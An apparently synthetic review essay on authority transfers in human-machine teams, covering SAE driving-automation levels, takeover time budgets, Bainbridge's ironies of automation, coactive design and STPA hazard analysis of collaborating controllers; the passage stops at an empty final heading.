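# Unequal Partners: Interdependence in Human-Machine Teams and the Safe Transfer of Authority

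## Teams of people and machines, and how authority passes between them

A human-machine team consists of at least one person and one machine that pursue a shared aim and adjust to each other. Pilots fly with autopilots, motorists drive with systems that steer and brake, and rescue crews search rubble with drones. Engineers, psychologists and lawyers all study such teams, but their vocabulary is inconsistent. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists ten overlapping concepts, from "human-machine interaction" to "human-autonomy teaming", which it reserves for interdependent work with agents that act on their own.

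In most shared tasks, one member has to give way to another at some point. A motorist hands the driving to the car on a long straight road and takes it back before the exit. An autopilot disconnects and the pilots take over flying. Authority here means the right to decide or act on a given matter, and a transfer of authority occurs whenever that right passes from one team member to another, in either direction.

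Gillespie (2022), in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, argues that when team members depend on each other and have very different capabilities, making the transfer of authority between them safe and trusted is a serious challenge for the whole system. Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, bases this on systems engineering and law and offers no measurements. The claim therefore needs testing against other kinds of evidence, which may not agree with each other: theory, hazard analysis, mathematical models, experiments, accident reports and records of daily use.

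### A team, or a user with a tool

*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, takes its definition of a team from research on human teams. A team has two or more members with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but these are not teammates, because none of them shares an understanding of the task or has capabilities that interlock with the soldier's own. Several people who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. Gillespie makes a similar distinction. In the simplest arrangement, a person instructs predictable subsystems and does all the adapting, whereas Gillespie is concerned with teams in which tasks move between members automatically as conditions change. Gillespie concedes that a system that only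 switches behaviour at fixed thresholds might be an adaptive controller rather than a team.

Some researchers would not call machines teammates at all. The committee cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who thinks the word misleads users about what machines can do, and who prefers terms such as "supertools" because they make plain whose goals the machine serves. The committee answers that armed forces have long worked with animals, and that members of a team need not be equal in capability, responsibility or authority. A search dog need not search the way a person does. This answers the logical point but not Shneiderman's practical worry, because a person who takes a machine for a colleague may rely on it to notice what a colleague would.

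The property that matters for transfers of authority is interdependence, which means that what one team member can do well or safely depends on what another does. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) bases the idea on capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that an activity requires. A robot that can lift 50 pounds lacks the capacity to lift a heavier load without a person's help. This is "hard" interdependence, because the job fails without the help. "Soft" interdependence covers help that the partner could manage without, such as a remark that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect, from their own work, that skill with soft interdependence separates great teams from good ones.

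Dividing up tasks leaves out most of this. Johnson and colleagues argue that assigning each job to whoever does it best misses the heart of joint work, because if assignment were enough, nobody would need to coordinate. They give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the missing sight, but it now needs to know where to go, a need that did not exist until the two set out together. Sharing the work of driving also creates needs that would not appear on a list of driving tasks. If the machine steers and the driver watches, the driver has to know what the machine has detected, and the machine has to register whether the driver is watching.

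### The capability gap

People in a human team differ too, but within a familiar range. The capability gap between a person and a machine (the difference in what each can perceive, do, explain and sustain) is wider and more uneven.

The machine's clearest advantage is speed. An automatic brake can act almost as soon as its sensors register a hazard, whereas a person has to see the hazard, interpret it and move. Warnings do not close this gap. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) point out in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that people do not always respond to warnings, and need time to interpret the ones they do respond to. Machines also have more endurance, since people struggle to stay alert over a process that seldom needs them. But this endurance holds only within the machine's operating limits, the conditions in which its designers meant it to work unaided. Heavy rain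 or a missing lane marking may put it outside them.

People usually have a broader understanding of situations than machines do. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow, without needing a rule about balls. Gillespie observes that an AI system will always produce some solution, even where a sensible person would see that none is acceptable. Gillespie adds that "reasonable" is a social and legal word that engineers cannot easily turn into a limit in software.

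Explanation is harder to score. A person may be unable to follow why a learning algorithm made a particular choice. Gillespie thinks people will still accept a choice that fits their own understanding of the problem, provided the machine can display the options it compared. A subsystem that goes on learning may also change its behaviour after its partners have formed expectations of it. The machine has to infer that a person is overloaded from indirect signs such as slow responses.

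Legal responsibility differs from all of these because only people and organisations can answer for harm, and no faster processor or better sensor will change that. Gillespie condenses the legal position into one design requirement, that an inquiry must be able to trace every decision and action of the team to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies it. The member that reacts fastest often understands least of the wider scene and is never legally responsible, so no fixed assignment of authority suits every moment.

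### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

People confuse these four in everyday speech, but a motorway example shows how they differ. A car's system steers and keeps its distance while the driver has a duty to supervise. The driver is looking at a phone when the lorry in front brakes hard.

At that moment the machine has control, meaning that it is actually steering events. Only the machine can stop in time, since the driver cannot look up and reach the pedal soon enough. Yet the driver still has the authority to overrule the system and remains responsible. The standard classification of driving automation, SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), covers a similar case, in which someone who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". If the designers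 had given the machine no authority to brake hard without an instruction, only the driver would have the right to prevent the crash, and the driver could not act in time.

### The ways authority moves

A takeover is a transfer in which a human assumes control that a machine was exercising. The machine may ask for it with a takeover request. SAE's early summary sheet, *Automated driving*, calls this a "request to intervene", a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. Some takeovers can be planned. For example, a map shows the end of a motorway many minutes ahead, so the car can prepare its driver. Others follow a sensor fault or an unexpected obstacle, and the human then receives the task when it is hardest. A person who hands a task to a machine can usually choose a quiet moment, but the machine must be within its operating limits and must have accepted the task.

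Either side can also seize authority without a request, as a driver does by grabbing the wheel. Whether a machine should do so is more contentious. Inagaki and Sheridan consider a driver who is late to brake and one who begins a lane change as a faster car comes up from behind. In both cases the machine could either warn the driver or act. In the lane change, it could stiffen the steering wheel, which a determined driver can overcome, or temporarily ignore the driver's steering. Inagaki and Sheridan argue from probabilities that safety may require the machine to take over by itself when the human is late, although much of the design tradition holds that the human must keep final authority. They grant that the machine can be wrong, and that needless emergency braking on a clear road may cause a collision from behind.

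SAE excludes automatic emergency braking from its classification, reasoning that a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. Inagaki and Sheridan describe the same event as a temporary trade of authority. The two descriptions are compatible, because authority moves to the machine for a second or two while the driver keeps the role and the responsibility that comes with it.

A referral transfers much less authority, because the machine keeps the task and sends a human a single question. Johnson and colleagues describe a robot, built by Terrence Fong, that sent its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" and "Can I drive through?", and made the decision itself if no answer came in time. Driverless vehicles also use referrals. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) distinguishes remote assistance, in which a distant person tells a stuck vehicle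 where to go, from remote driving, in which that person takes over the whole driving task. Gillespie would make referral a general rule by giving each part of a system an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without consulting the level above. A person answering a referral avoids a sudden takeover but still has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene without having followed what led to it. Gillespie also warns that a high rate of false alarms would destroy trust.

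### Levels of driving automation

Much of the evidence on transfers of authority comes from cars, and researchers commonly describe it using SAE's six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. The three levels that matter most differ mainly in who serves as the fallback, the person or system that must bring the vehicle to safety when the one in control cannot continue.

At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The driver is always the fallback and must be ready to take control "with or without warning", in the words of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the entire driving task within its operating limits. The person may stop watching the road but must respond to a takeover request. At Level 4, high automation, the system handles any fallback itself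 within its operating limits, so nobody has to respond. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is not strict, since the 2021 revision allows some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to people inside the vehicle at Level 4, according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*.

SAE assigns a level to whichever feature is running at the time, based on the role its designers expect the person to play, regardless of what the person is actually doing. One car can therefore pass through several levels in a single journey, and each change is a transfer of authority that may also shift responsibility. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) places the dividing line between Level 2, where the driver is liable, and Level 3, where the manufacturer is. The Law Commissions of England and Scotland, whose report Gillespie summarises, found the levels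 legally meaningless and distinguished only between vehicles that drive themselves and those that do not.

Carmakers are pulling back from Level 3, the middle level of automation. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and it expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with two models, because the systems are expensive and work only in narrow conditions. It also reports that hands-free Level 2 systems are spreading. These changes leave more drivers in the supervising role. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) places Waymo's cars at Level 4, but people still have a role at that level. In August 2026, AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicles, published guidance on training the remote assistants who support Level 4 and 5 fleets (AVSC, 2026).

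### Tight coupling and the time budget

Two members of a team are tightly coupled when one must respond soon after the other acts. Gillespie imagines a care robot that offers an elderly person medicine and, if refused, tries again five minutes later. After several refusals, a medical professional would step in. Everyone involved has minutes to think, but on a motorway there are only seconds. Designers use the term "time budget" for the time between a takeover request and the moment by which the human must be in effective control.

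With a ten-second time budget, a car at 100 km/h travels about 278 metres between the request for the driver to take over and the deadline. If the driver spends six of those seconds (an invented figure, for illustration) putting down a book and making sense of the traffic, the car covers 167 metres, leaving 111 for braking or steering. At 130 km/h, the speed to which the United Nations standard for Level 3 systems now extends, according to S&P Global, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. The driver gets the intended time budget only if the system can foresee the hazard early enough. If the sensors first pick up a stationary object at 100 metres, a car at 100 km/h will reach it in 3.6 seconds.

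Inagaki and Sheridan also point out that a machine that gathers more data before warning the driver will judge the hazard better and give fewer false warnings, but will leave the driver less time to react. Even a driver who fully understands the situation can run out of time. They suggest that it may be unwise to blame the human in such a case just because the human held all the authority.

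## What theory says about depending on an unlike partner

A driver can have enough time to take over and still do it badly. In most of the explanations theorists have offered, working alongside a machine changes what a person knows, practises and notices. The best-known explanation was about industrial plants and came long before cars could steer themselves.

### Ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the more advanced a plant's automatic control system is, the more may depend on the human operator who stands by for trouble. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them. Usually the operator must still check that the automatic system is working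 and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not.

Taking over a process requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings the output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a novice after taking over. If the output then goes off target, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or the last correction was clumsy, and each further correction adds to the workload. Something is probably already wrong with the plant, since the operator had to step in. Bainbridge concludes that an operator who is taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

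Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is doing, so manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Traffic is usually easier to read than a large plant, but a driver with a ten-second time budget has about a hundredth of that time.

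Bainbridge thought that monitoring, as usually conceived, was impossible for a person. She cites vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer works faster and takes more factors into account than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, perhaps using the same intuition that the designers thought inadequate.

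Written procedures cover only the faults that somebody foresaw. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 paper on electric aircraft by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, mostly NASA researchers, reports aviation figures that fit this point. Among major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe, equipment malfunctions posed a threat in 55%, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no set procedure for the malfunction. The sample shows that pilots do have to handle malfunctions without a set procedure, but it cannot show how well they do so, because it leaves out the incidents they failed to rescue.

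Later researchers named parts of this argument, and several of those names appear in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The "lumberjack effect" is that more automation improves results when all goes well but makes people more dependent on it, which may make failures worse. The "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable a system is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of critical information when they need it. Automation is often meant to free people for other tasks, so a user who looks away may be using the product as its makers hoped. A more reliable machine fails less often but hands over to a less prepared person, and we can't tell from the theory alone which effect is larger.

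Bainbridge did not expect training to prepare operators for every failure. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, even an operator who had been in full control would have no useful knowledge of it, so the machine must respond reliably by itself. If engineers cannot achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

### What partners need from each other

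Bainbridge's operator no longer follows what the process is doing. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) examines how partners keep track of each other. It starts from the linguist Herbert Clark's account of conversation, in which two people have to follow each other, take turns and repair misunderstandings. Work counts as "joint activity" if the parties intend to work together and each one's actions depend on the other's. Two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms don't meet this definition, because neither one's playing depends on the other's.

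Partners in a joint activity enter into a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to do what coordination requires. Klein and colleagues illustrate it with a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to follow Alice home from a party because he does not know the way. If Alice has agreed to lead, she will slow down, avoid weaving through traffic and tell him before she drops out. If she has only heard from someone else that Bob may be following, she might see him take a wrong turn, assume he now knows the way, and leave him. An automated car and its driver run a similar risk. If the system switches off with only a small change of icon, or the driver starts to read and the car does not detect it, one partner has stopped coordinating while the other carries on as before.

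A companion article, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), applies the theory to machines. Besides the compact, partners must be able to predict each other, redirect each other and maintain common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Klein and colleagues stress that maintaining common ground is a process of checking and repairing, and that common ground includes what has happened so far as well as what each partner knew at the start. A driver who looks up after twenty minutes still knows the car and the rules of the road, but has missed what happened on the journey and has to work out the current traffic from scratch.

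Machines do these things poorly, for reasons that better hardware would not fix. A machine that adapts to its user becomes harder to predict, which may make the user reluctant to adapt in return. Pilots of highly automated airliners have wondered what the flight management system was doing, why, and what it would do next. They could often guess these things about a colleague by imagining themselves in the same position, but this rarely works with a machine. Machines, in turn, miss pauses, hurried movements and other signs that a person is struggling.

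The article's most useful example for transfers of authority is ice on an aircraft's wing. The ice makes the lift uneven, but the automation compensates, so the aircraft flies normally and the crew may notice nothing. When the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew takes over late and unprepared, with the aircraft already hard to handle, in what the article calls a "bumpy transfer of control". Bainbridge had described the same problem in industrial plants, where automatic control can mask a growing fault until nobody can contain it. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but because the threshold doesn't adjust to context, the alarm tends to sound too early and too often, or too late.

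### Coactive design

Johnson and colleagues turned these ideas into a method, coactive design, which asks designers to support interdependence as well as to give machines more abilities of their own. It has three requirements, each of which applies to both partners:

- Observability means that each can see and interpret the relevant parts of the other's state, and what the other knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
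- Predictability means that each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- Directability means that each can influence the other, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already named observability and directability as the two basic needs, and treated seeing what the machine will do next as part of observability. Johnson and colleagues do not want designers to maximise observability, predictability or directability, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

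To find out how much is enough, the designer makes an interdependence analysis table. The designer lists the steps of a task and the capacities each step requires, then asks whether each member could perform the step alone reliably, alone but not reliably, only in part, or not at all. Next, the designer asks whether another member could help, and whether that help is essential or just makes the work more reliable or efficient. The entries show what each member has to see, predict or direct.

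Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Operators worked at a distance with a simulated humanoid robot, and one of its tasks was to pick up a hose and connect it. A simplified analysis of the picking up looks like this:

| Step | Robot alone | Operator alone | Who can help | What the interface must provide |
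|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | No | Yes, from video | The operator must help the robot | A live picture, and a way to mark the hose's position for the robot |
| Keep balance while walking | Yes, if the software is good enough | No, because of a half-second delay in the link | Nobody | Nothing that would help in time |
| Position the hand | Not always reliably | Not always reliably | Each can help the other | A preview of what the arm can reach, and a way to adjust it |
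| Check the grip | No | Yes, with a suitable view | The operator must help the robot | A view from any angle, because the hand hides the hose |

The table also shows where authority can safely be transferred. Either member can position the hand, so control of that step can pass between them if the interface gives the receiver what it needs. Nobody can take over the balancing, so Johnson and colleagues put much of their effort into making the walking software reliable. Emergency braking on a motorway is similar.

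When the team first automated the grasp, its design ignored the last row. The robot replayed a recorded sequence from start to finish. It could not check its own grip, and the operator no longer had a chance to check it, so the attempts kept failing. The team then let the operator step through the sequence with a preview of each action, and finally change, repeat or skip actions. In the five contest runs of the hose task, half of the 50 sequences ran without intervention. Eight sequences failed to achieve their purpose, and the team recovered from all eight.

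Johnson and colleagues' team won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. Both robots fell 12 times, which fits the claim that the winners were better at recovering, but the contest was not a controlled test. Teams differed in skill, software and much else, and the people who devised the method also used it. They had up to 30 minutes for each attempt and paused the robot's sequences about nine times in each hose run. A driver on a motorway cannot pause, so the result is weak evidence about transfers that must happen quickly.

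### The case for and against levels

A rival approach focuses on how much of the work the machine does. The National Academies define a level of automation by how designers divide a task between human and machine, drawing on several earlier works, including one by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000. The division may differ between stages. For example, a machine might gather and combine the information and leave the decision to a person. SAE's six levels apply a similar idea to driving.

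Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, call levels of automation "incomplete and insufficient" for designing complex teams, largely because they neglect interdependence. Imagine two cars with Level 2 systems. One displays the vehicles its sensors have detected, and the other displays only a steering-wheel icon. Although both cars have the same level, only the first display would let a driver see that the system has missed a motorcycle. According to the National Academies, other critics object that levels assume a fixed division of work and treat people and machines as interchangeable.

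The National Academies also report the reply of two researchers, David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who say that levels of automation give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that levels can change during operation, and that designers have to decide how much to automate in any case. They add that levels let researchers study systematically how automation affects awareness, workload and performance. This last point is the strongest, because an experimenter needs something to vary. The committee concludes from such studies that automating a whole function, from gathering data to acting, puts people furthest out of the loop, while automation that helps them understand a situation is least likely to do so. Intermediate levels improve awareness, but generally not enough. An interdependence table could not have produced such a general finding, because it describes one team doing one task. But a designer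 cannot work out from the level alone what to put on the display, and so has reason to use both approaches.

If the level of automation changes during operation, researchers call the automation "adaptive" when the system decides when to change it and "adaptable" when the person does. A person who chooses the moment can prepare for it. A review by Gloria Calhoun, which the National Academies cite, found that adaptable systems generally did better on workload, performance and user preference, though the research was limited. But a person may be too busy to make the change just when it would help most.

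### Responsibility without authority

Levels do not determine who is responsible for the result. Neogi and colleagues describe a mismatch between authority and responsibility, in which one agent has the authority to perform an activity and another is responsible for its outcome. The responsible agent then has the additional task of monitoring the other.

One example is an electric aircraft that takes off vertically and then flies on its wings. Earlier studies had found that these aircraft were hard to control when returning to vertical flight, so engineers proposed an automatic hover mode. The mode could switch itself on below a certain speed, slow the aircraft at a set rate, or bring it to a hover at a set point. Some versions may leave the pilot less aware of what is happening and less able to intervene, so the pilot has to check the displays often. A mode that switches itself on can also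 cause mode confusion, because the pilot did not turn it on.

Combined with Bainbridge's argument, this becomes a circle. Designers give the machine authority because it performs better, which obliges the responsible person to monitor it. The machine seldom fails, so the person's attention drifts, and they cannot intervene well in the rare failure they are responsible for handling. Neogi and colleagues question one step in this argument. They point out that the often-cited Fitts report found people to be poor *passive* monitors, which does not make them poor monitors in general. Some of the poor monitoring may come from the displays and the task, which designers can change.

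A mismatch between responsibility and authority need not be a fault. Managers answer for work that their staff have authority to do, and organisations could hardly function otherwise. But a manager can usually ask what is going on, predict a colleague's behaviour and give new instructions in time. When a machine allows none of this, its supervisor is still responsible for its work but lacks the means to meet that responsibility.

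### Teammate or tool

Neogi and colleagues observe that US airworthiness rules assume an aircraft is a tool used by pilots who are responsible for its safety. Ben Shneiderman, who finds the word "teammate" misleading, would keep that assumption.

The theory of joint activity helps to explain how the word "teammate" could mislead. People infer a partner's intentions by imagining themselves in the partner's place, which works badly with machines. Neogi and colleagues add that fluid interaction with a machine that *appears* to act independently, adapt and learn can trigger people's readiness to cooperate socially. This can happen even though current systems can't survey their surroundings, decide and learn well enough to meet Neogi and colleagues' own standard for a teammate.

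In *No AI Is an Island* (2019), Matthew Johnson, who also led the work on coactive design, and Alonso Vera argue for teaming mainly by arguing against replacing people. They say that designers who see people as the source of errors compare real human failures with imagined machine perfection and overlook the problems people quietly fix. They cite a 2013 study in which commercial pilots reported dealing with a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. They argue that if even one in ten thousand of those situations could have ended in an accident, there would be accidents every day without the pilots. This illustrates their point but doesn't estimate lives saved, because the one-in-ten-thousand figure is their supposition and the other figure depends on what pilots chose to report.

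They propose that machines need "teaming intelligence", the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence. They think this need grows as machines become more capable, and note that more advanced airliners typically require longer pilot training than their predecessors.

Much of this still applies without the word "teammate." A designer who sees a machine as a tool can still make it show when it is close to its limits, although one who sees it as a partner is less likely to forget. Shneiderman's objection concerns the user, and the case for teaming does not answer it. Experiments can test whether people rely too much on a machine when they hear it described as a teammate. *Ten Challenges* more cautiously compares the machines that may one day join teams to young children or novices, who take things literally and anticipate poorly. The paper said in 2004 that no automation then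 available or in prospect could enter fully into a Basic Compact. Machines have since become far better at conversation, but a fluent machine can still fail to warn its partner that it is about to drop out.

### A physics of interdependence

William Lawless of Paine College in Georgia has proposed the most ambitious and least tested theory. In *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022), he argues that social scientists cannot explain teams by adding up data about individuals. In a small restaurant, the waiter, the cashier and the cook each see a different part of the business. Their accounts may not correlate at all, so pooling them will not reveal how the restaurant works. Lawless compares this to a drawing that can look like two faces or a candlestick, but never both at once. He hopes to relate a team's structure to its performance mathematically,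 partly through entropy, a physical measure of disorder. He thinks a machine should alert its partners when it perceives a change in the situation and should voice doubts about the team's decisions.

Lawless calls this theory a "physics-in-progress". The review's main case study, the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because Lawless selected the crash after it happened. A proper test may be hard to arrange, because the closed laboratory conditions that let researchers isolate a cause are, for Lawless, part of what has held the field back. The theory is also hard to reconcile with coactive design. If nobody can take a team apart to see why it works, a table that lists its members' abilities step by step must miss something. Johnson and colleagues partly allow for this by asking designers to judge every change by its effect on the whole system.

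### What argument can establish without measurement

Some of these claims need no experiment to support them, and a designer who overlooks them has made a mistake. For example, a person cannot check each of a computer's decisions in real time if the computer decides faster than the person can follow. Similarly, an operator who has to judge whether a robot can pass an obstacle needs to see the obstacle.

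Theoretical argument is a much weaker guide to the size of an effect, and sometimes to its direction. Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young, who found that people performed better with manual control when they controlled a single thing, but better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. She also cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots on autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot gave them time to think. The same automation can therefore reduce a person's attention in one situation and free it in another. Only simulators and records of use can show how long a driver takes to regain awareness or how fast a pilot's skill fades. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate unknown faults, which are among those that designers leave to the operator.

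## Hazard analysis: listing the ways a transfer can fail

Engineers can use hazard analysis to look for faults in a system before anyone builds it. *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, identifies the handover of control between a person and an autonomous system as a particular concern at this stage, partly because the person may need to know a lot about the situation.

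Traditional methods divide a system into parts, estimate how likely each part is to fail and combine the estimates. This works for pumps and relays but less well for transfers of authority, which can fail even when every part does exactly what its designers specified.

### Accidents without a broken part

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. So the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to work as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The power drove the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

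Designers make reversers depend on such switches because reversers are dangerous in flight. The pilots did what had always worked before. The accident came from the combination of this design and the pilots' actions, and replacing a part would not have prevented it.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats an event like this as a failure of control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer program or an organisation, has to keep the system within safe limits, and an accident can follow when it does not. It may fail because of a broken part, but also because of a missing signal, a badly chosen rule or a mistaken belief. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such causes in advance.

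### STPA in four steps

A Level 3 car is on a motorway, and its driver is reading, as Level 3 permits. Roadworks ahead close the car's lane and are outside its operating limits, so the driver has to take over.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as injury or damage, and then identifies hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Here, one hazard is that the car comes too close to a barrier or another vehicle. Driver distraction is a possible cause, not a hazard, and an analyst who starts from one cause may overlook the others. The analyst then restates the hazard as a safety constraint, which here is that the car must keep a safe distance.

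Next the analyst draws the control structure, with the driver at the top, the automated system below, and the steering and brakes at the bottom. Commands run down and feedback runs up. Another line runs from the driver to the wheel and pedals, bypassing the automated system. Each controller acts on a "process model", its internal picture of whatever it controls. In a person, this is usually called a mental model. Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same brakes, with neither able to detect the conflict.

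In the third step the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, which they call provably complete. For the automated system's steering, they might look like this:

- The system does not give the command. It provides no steering where the road bends at the roadworks, and the driver is still reading.
- The system gives the command when it should not. It follows the old lane markings into the closed lane.
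- The timing or order is wrong. The system starts to change lane after the gap in the next lane has closed.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The system lets go of the wheel halfway through the lane change.

Each entry must state its context, because designers would never include a command that was always unsafe. The context must describe the real situation, not what a controller believes about it, because the next step covers false beliefs.

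The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. The controller may have failed physically, its rule for choosing commands may be flawed, another controller may have given it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong. For example, if the driver does not steer at the cones because they think the system is still steering, the analyst has to ask why they think so. Perhaps the only sign that the system had switched off was a small icon, or perhaps the driver remembers that the system coped with roadworks last week, although those were on the other carriageway. A correct command may also fail to reach the wheels. Each explanation can become a design requirement.

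In this scheme a takeover request counts as feedback because it goes up to the driver and carries no authority. Leveson and Thomas make the same distinction in aviation, where pilots who declare an emergency oblige air traffic control to respond but do not command it. Analysts therefore identify a missing or late request in the fourth step, as a reason why the driver did not act. If they mislabel the request as a command, they will usually find the same problem one step earlier.

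Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA cost much less than older methods and found every scenario they found, plus many more, often involving software or no failure at all. But Leveson and Thomas promote the method, and the only source they give is MIT's own workshops on it, where people presented some of these comparisons. The additional scenarios also may not be important.

### Two controllers at once

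A transfer of authority involves at least two controllers, and how they are connected affects what can go wrong. Leveson and Thomas compare several arrangements. If two controllers act on the same process in parallel, either can respond quickly, but each may assume the other will. In a chain of command, responsibilities are clearer, but the top controller reacts more slowly and depends on the one below. The car at the roadworks combines these two arrangements, since the driver normally relies on the automated system but can also take the wheel.

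The usual third step examines one controller's command at a time, so it can miss hazards that arise from what two controllers do together. For example, it may be safe for the system to stop steering if the driver has the wheel, and for the driver to leave the wheel alone if the system is steering, but if both happen at once, nobody is steering.

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) aims to give analysts more guidance on such cases. It describes nine "collaborative control dynamics", or ways controllers work together. Transfer of authority is one, and shared authority is another. Three more concern whether partners understand the situation the same way, whether they coordinate directly, and whether they help each other complete control loops. The other four cover changes during operation in who has which authority, who ranks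 above whom, who belongs to the team and who is connected to whom.

The extended method, STPA-Teaming, looks for unsafe combinations of commands. Suppose the car has to slow down and move over, which requires braking and steering. The system, the driver, both or neither may steer, and the same four possibilities apply to braking, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 combinations.

| | Nobody brakes | System brakes | Driver brakes | Both brake |
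|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steers | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap and overlap |
| System steers | Gap | System does everything | Split | Overlap |
| Driver steers | Gap | Split | Driver does everything | Overlap |
| Both steer | Gap and overlap | Overlap | Overlap | Overlap |

Seven of the 16 combinations leave an action undone, and only two leave the whole task with one controller. The other 14 are not necessarily unsafe. In everyday use of adaptive cruise control, for example, the system brakes while the driver steers. If both partners brake, the car may just stop harder than necessary, but if both steer, they may pull in opposite directions. The analyst therefore has to judge each combination in context.

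Timing adds eight more cases, in which one controller starts or ends an action before the other starts or ends a different one. The earlier event can be a start or an end, so can the later one, and either action can come first, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. For example, if the driver starts to steer before the system starts to brake, the car enters the next lane at full speed. An analyst can also treat the system's steering and the driver's steering as the two actions. The case to avoid is then that the system stops steering before the driver starts.

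The number of combinations grows quickly. With *n* controllers and *m* actions that each could perform, there are 2^(*n* × *m*) ways to provide or withhold them. Two controllers with five actions have 1,024 combinations, and adding a remote assistant who can perform the same five raises the number to 32,768. In the MIT doctoral thesis *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin (2024) keeps the number manageable with an algorithm that works with abstractions, and automates part of the search. The analyst then looks for causes, first within each controller and then in the nine dynamics.

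### Testing the method on aircraft

Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi used their framework to classify 101 interactions from aerospace literature, ranging from formation flying and drone light shows to ground stations that would support a lone airline pilot. In the sample, systems not yet in service combined more of the dynamics than systems already in use. This suggests that designers are moving towards the arrangements that are hardest to analyse, but Kopeikin and colleagues warn that the sample does not represent all systems. Proposals may also look more ambitious than the products that result.

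The thesis also applies STPA-Teaming to crewed aircraft that work with uncrewed ones. Kopeikin found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is the best evidence for the extension, but Kopeikin both invented and applied the method, and a second look at any system may turn up something new. A fairer test would have independent teams analyze the same system for the same number of hours, with only some of them using STPA-Teaming.

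In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop (2024) later applied STPA-Teaming to aircraft that must keep a narrow laser beam pointed at each other. Bishop identified scenarios in which the aircraft lose the link through poor coordination as well as component failure. The method therefore works when someone other than its developer uses it, but Nancy Leveson supervised both theses, so this is not an independent check either.

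### Paired decision loops

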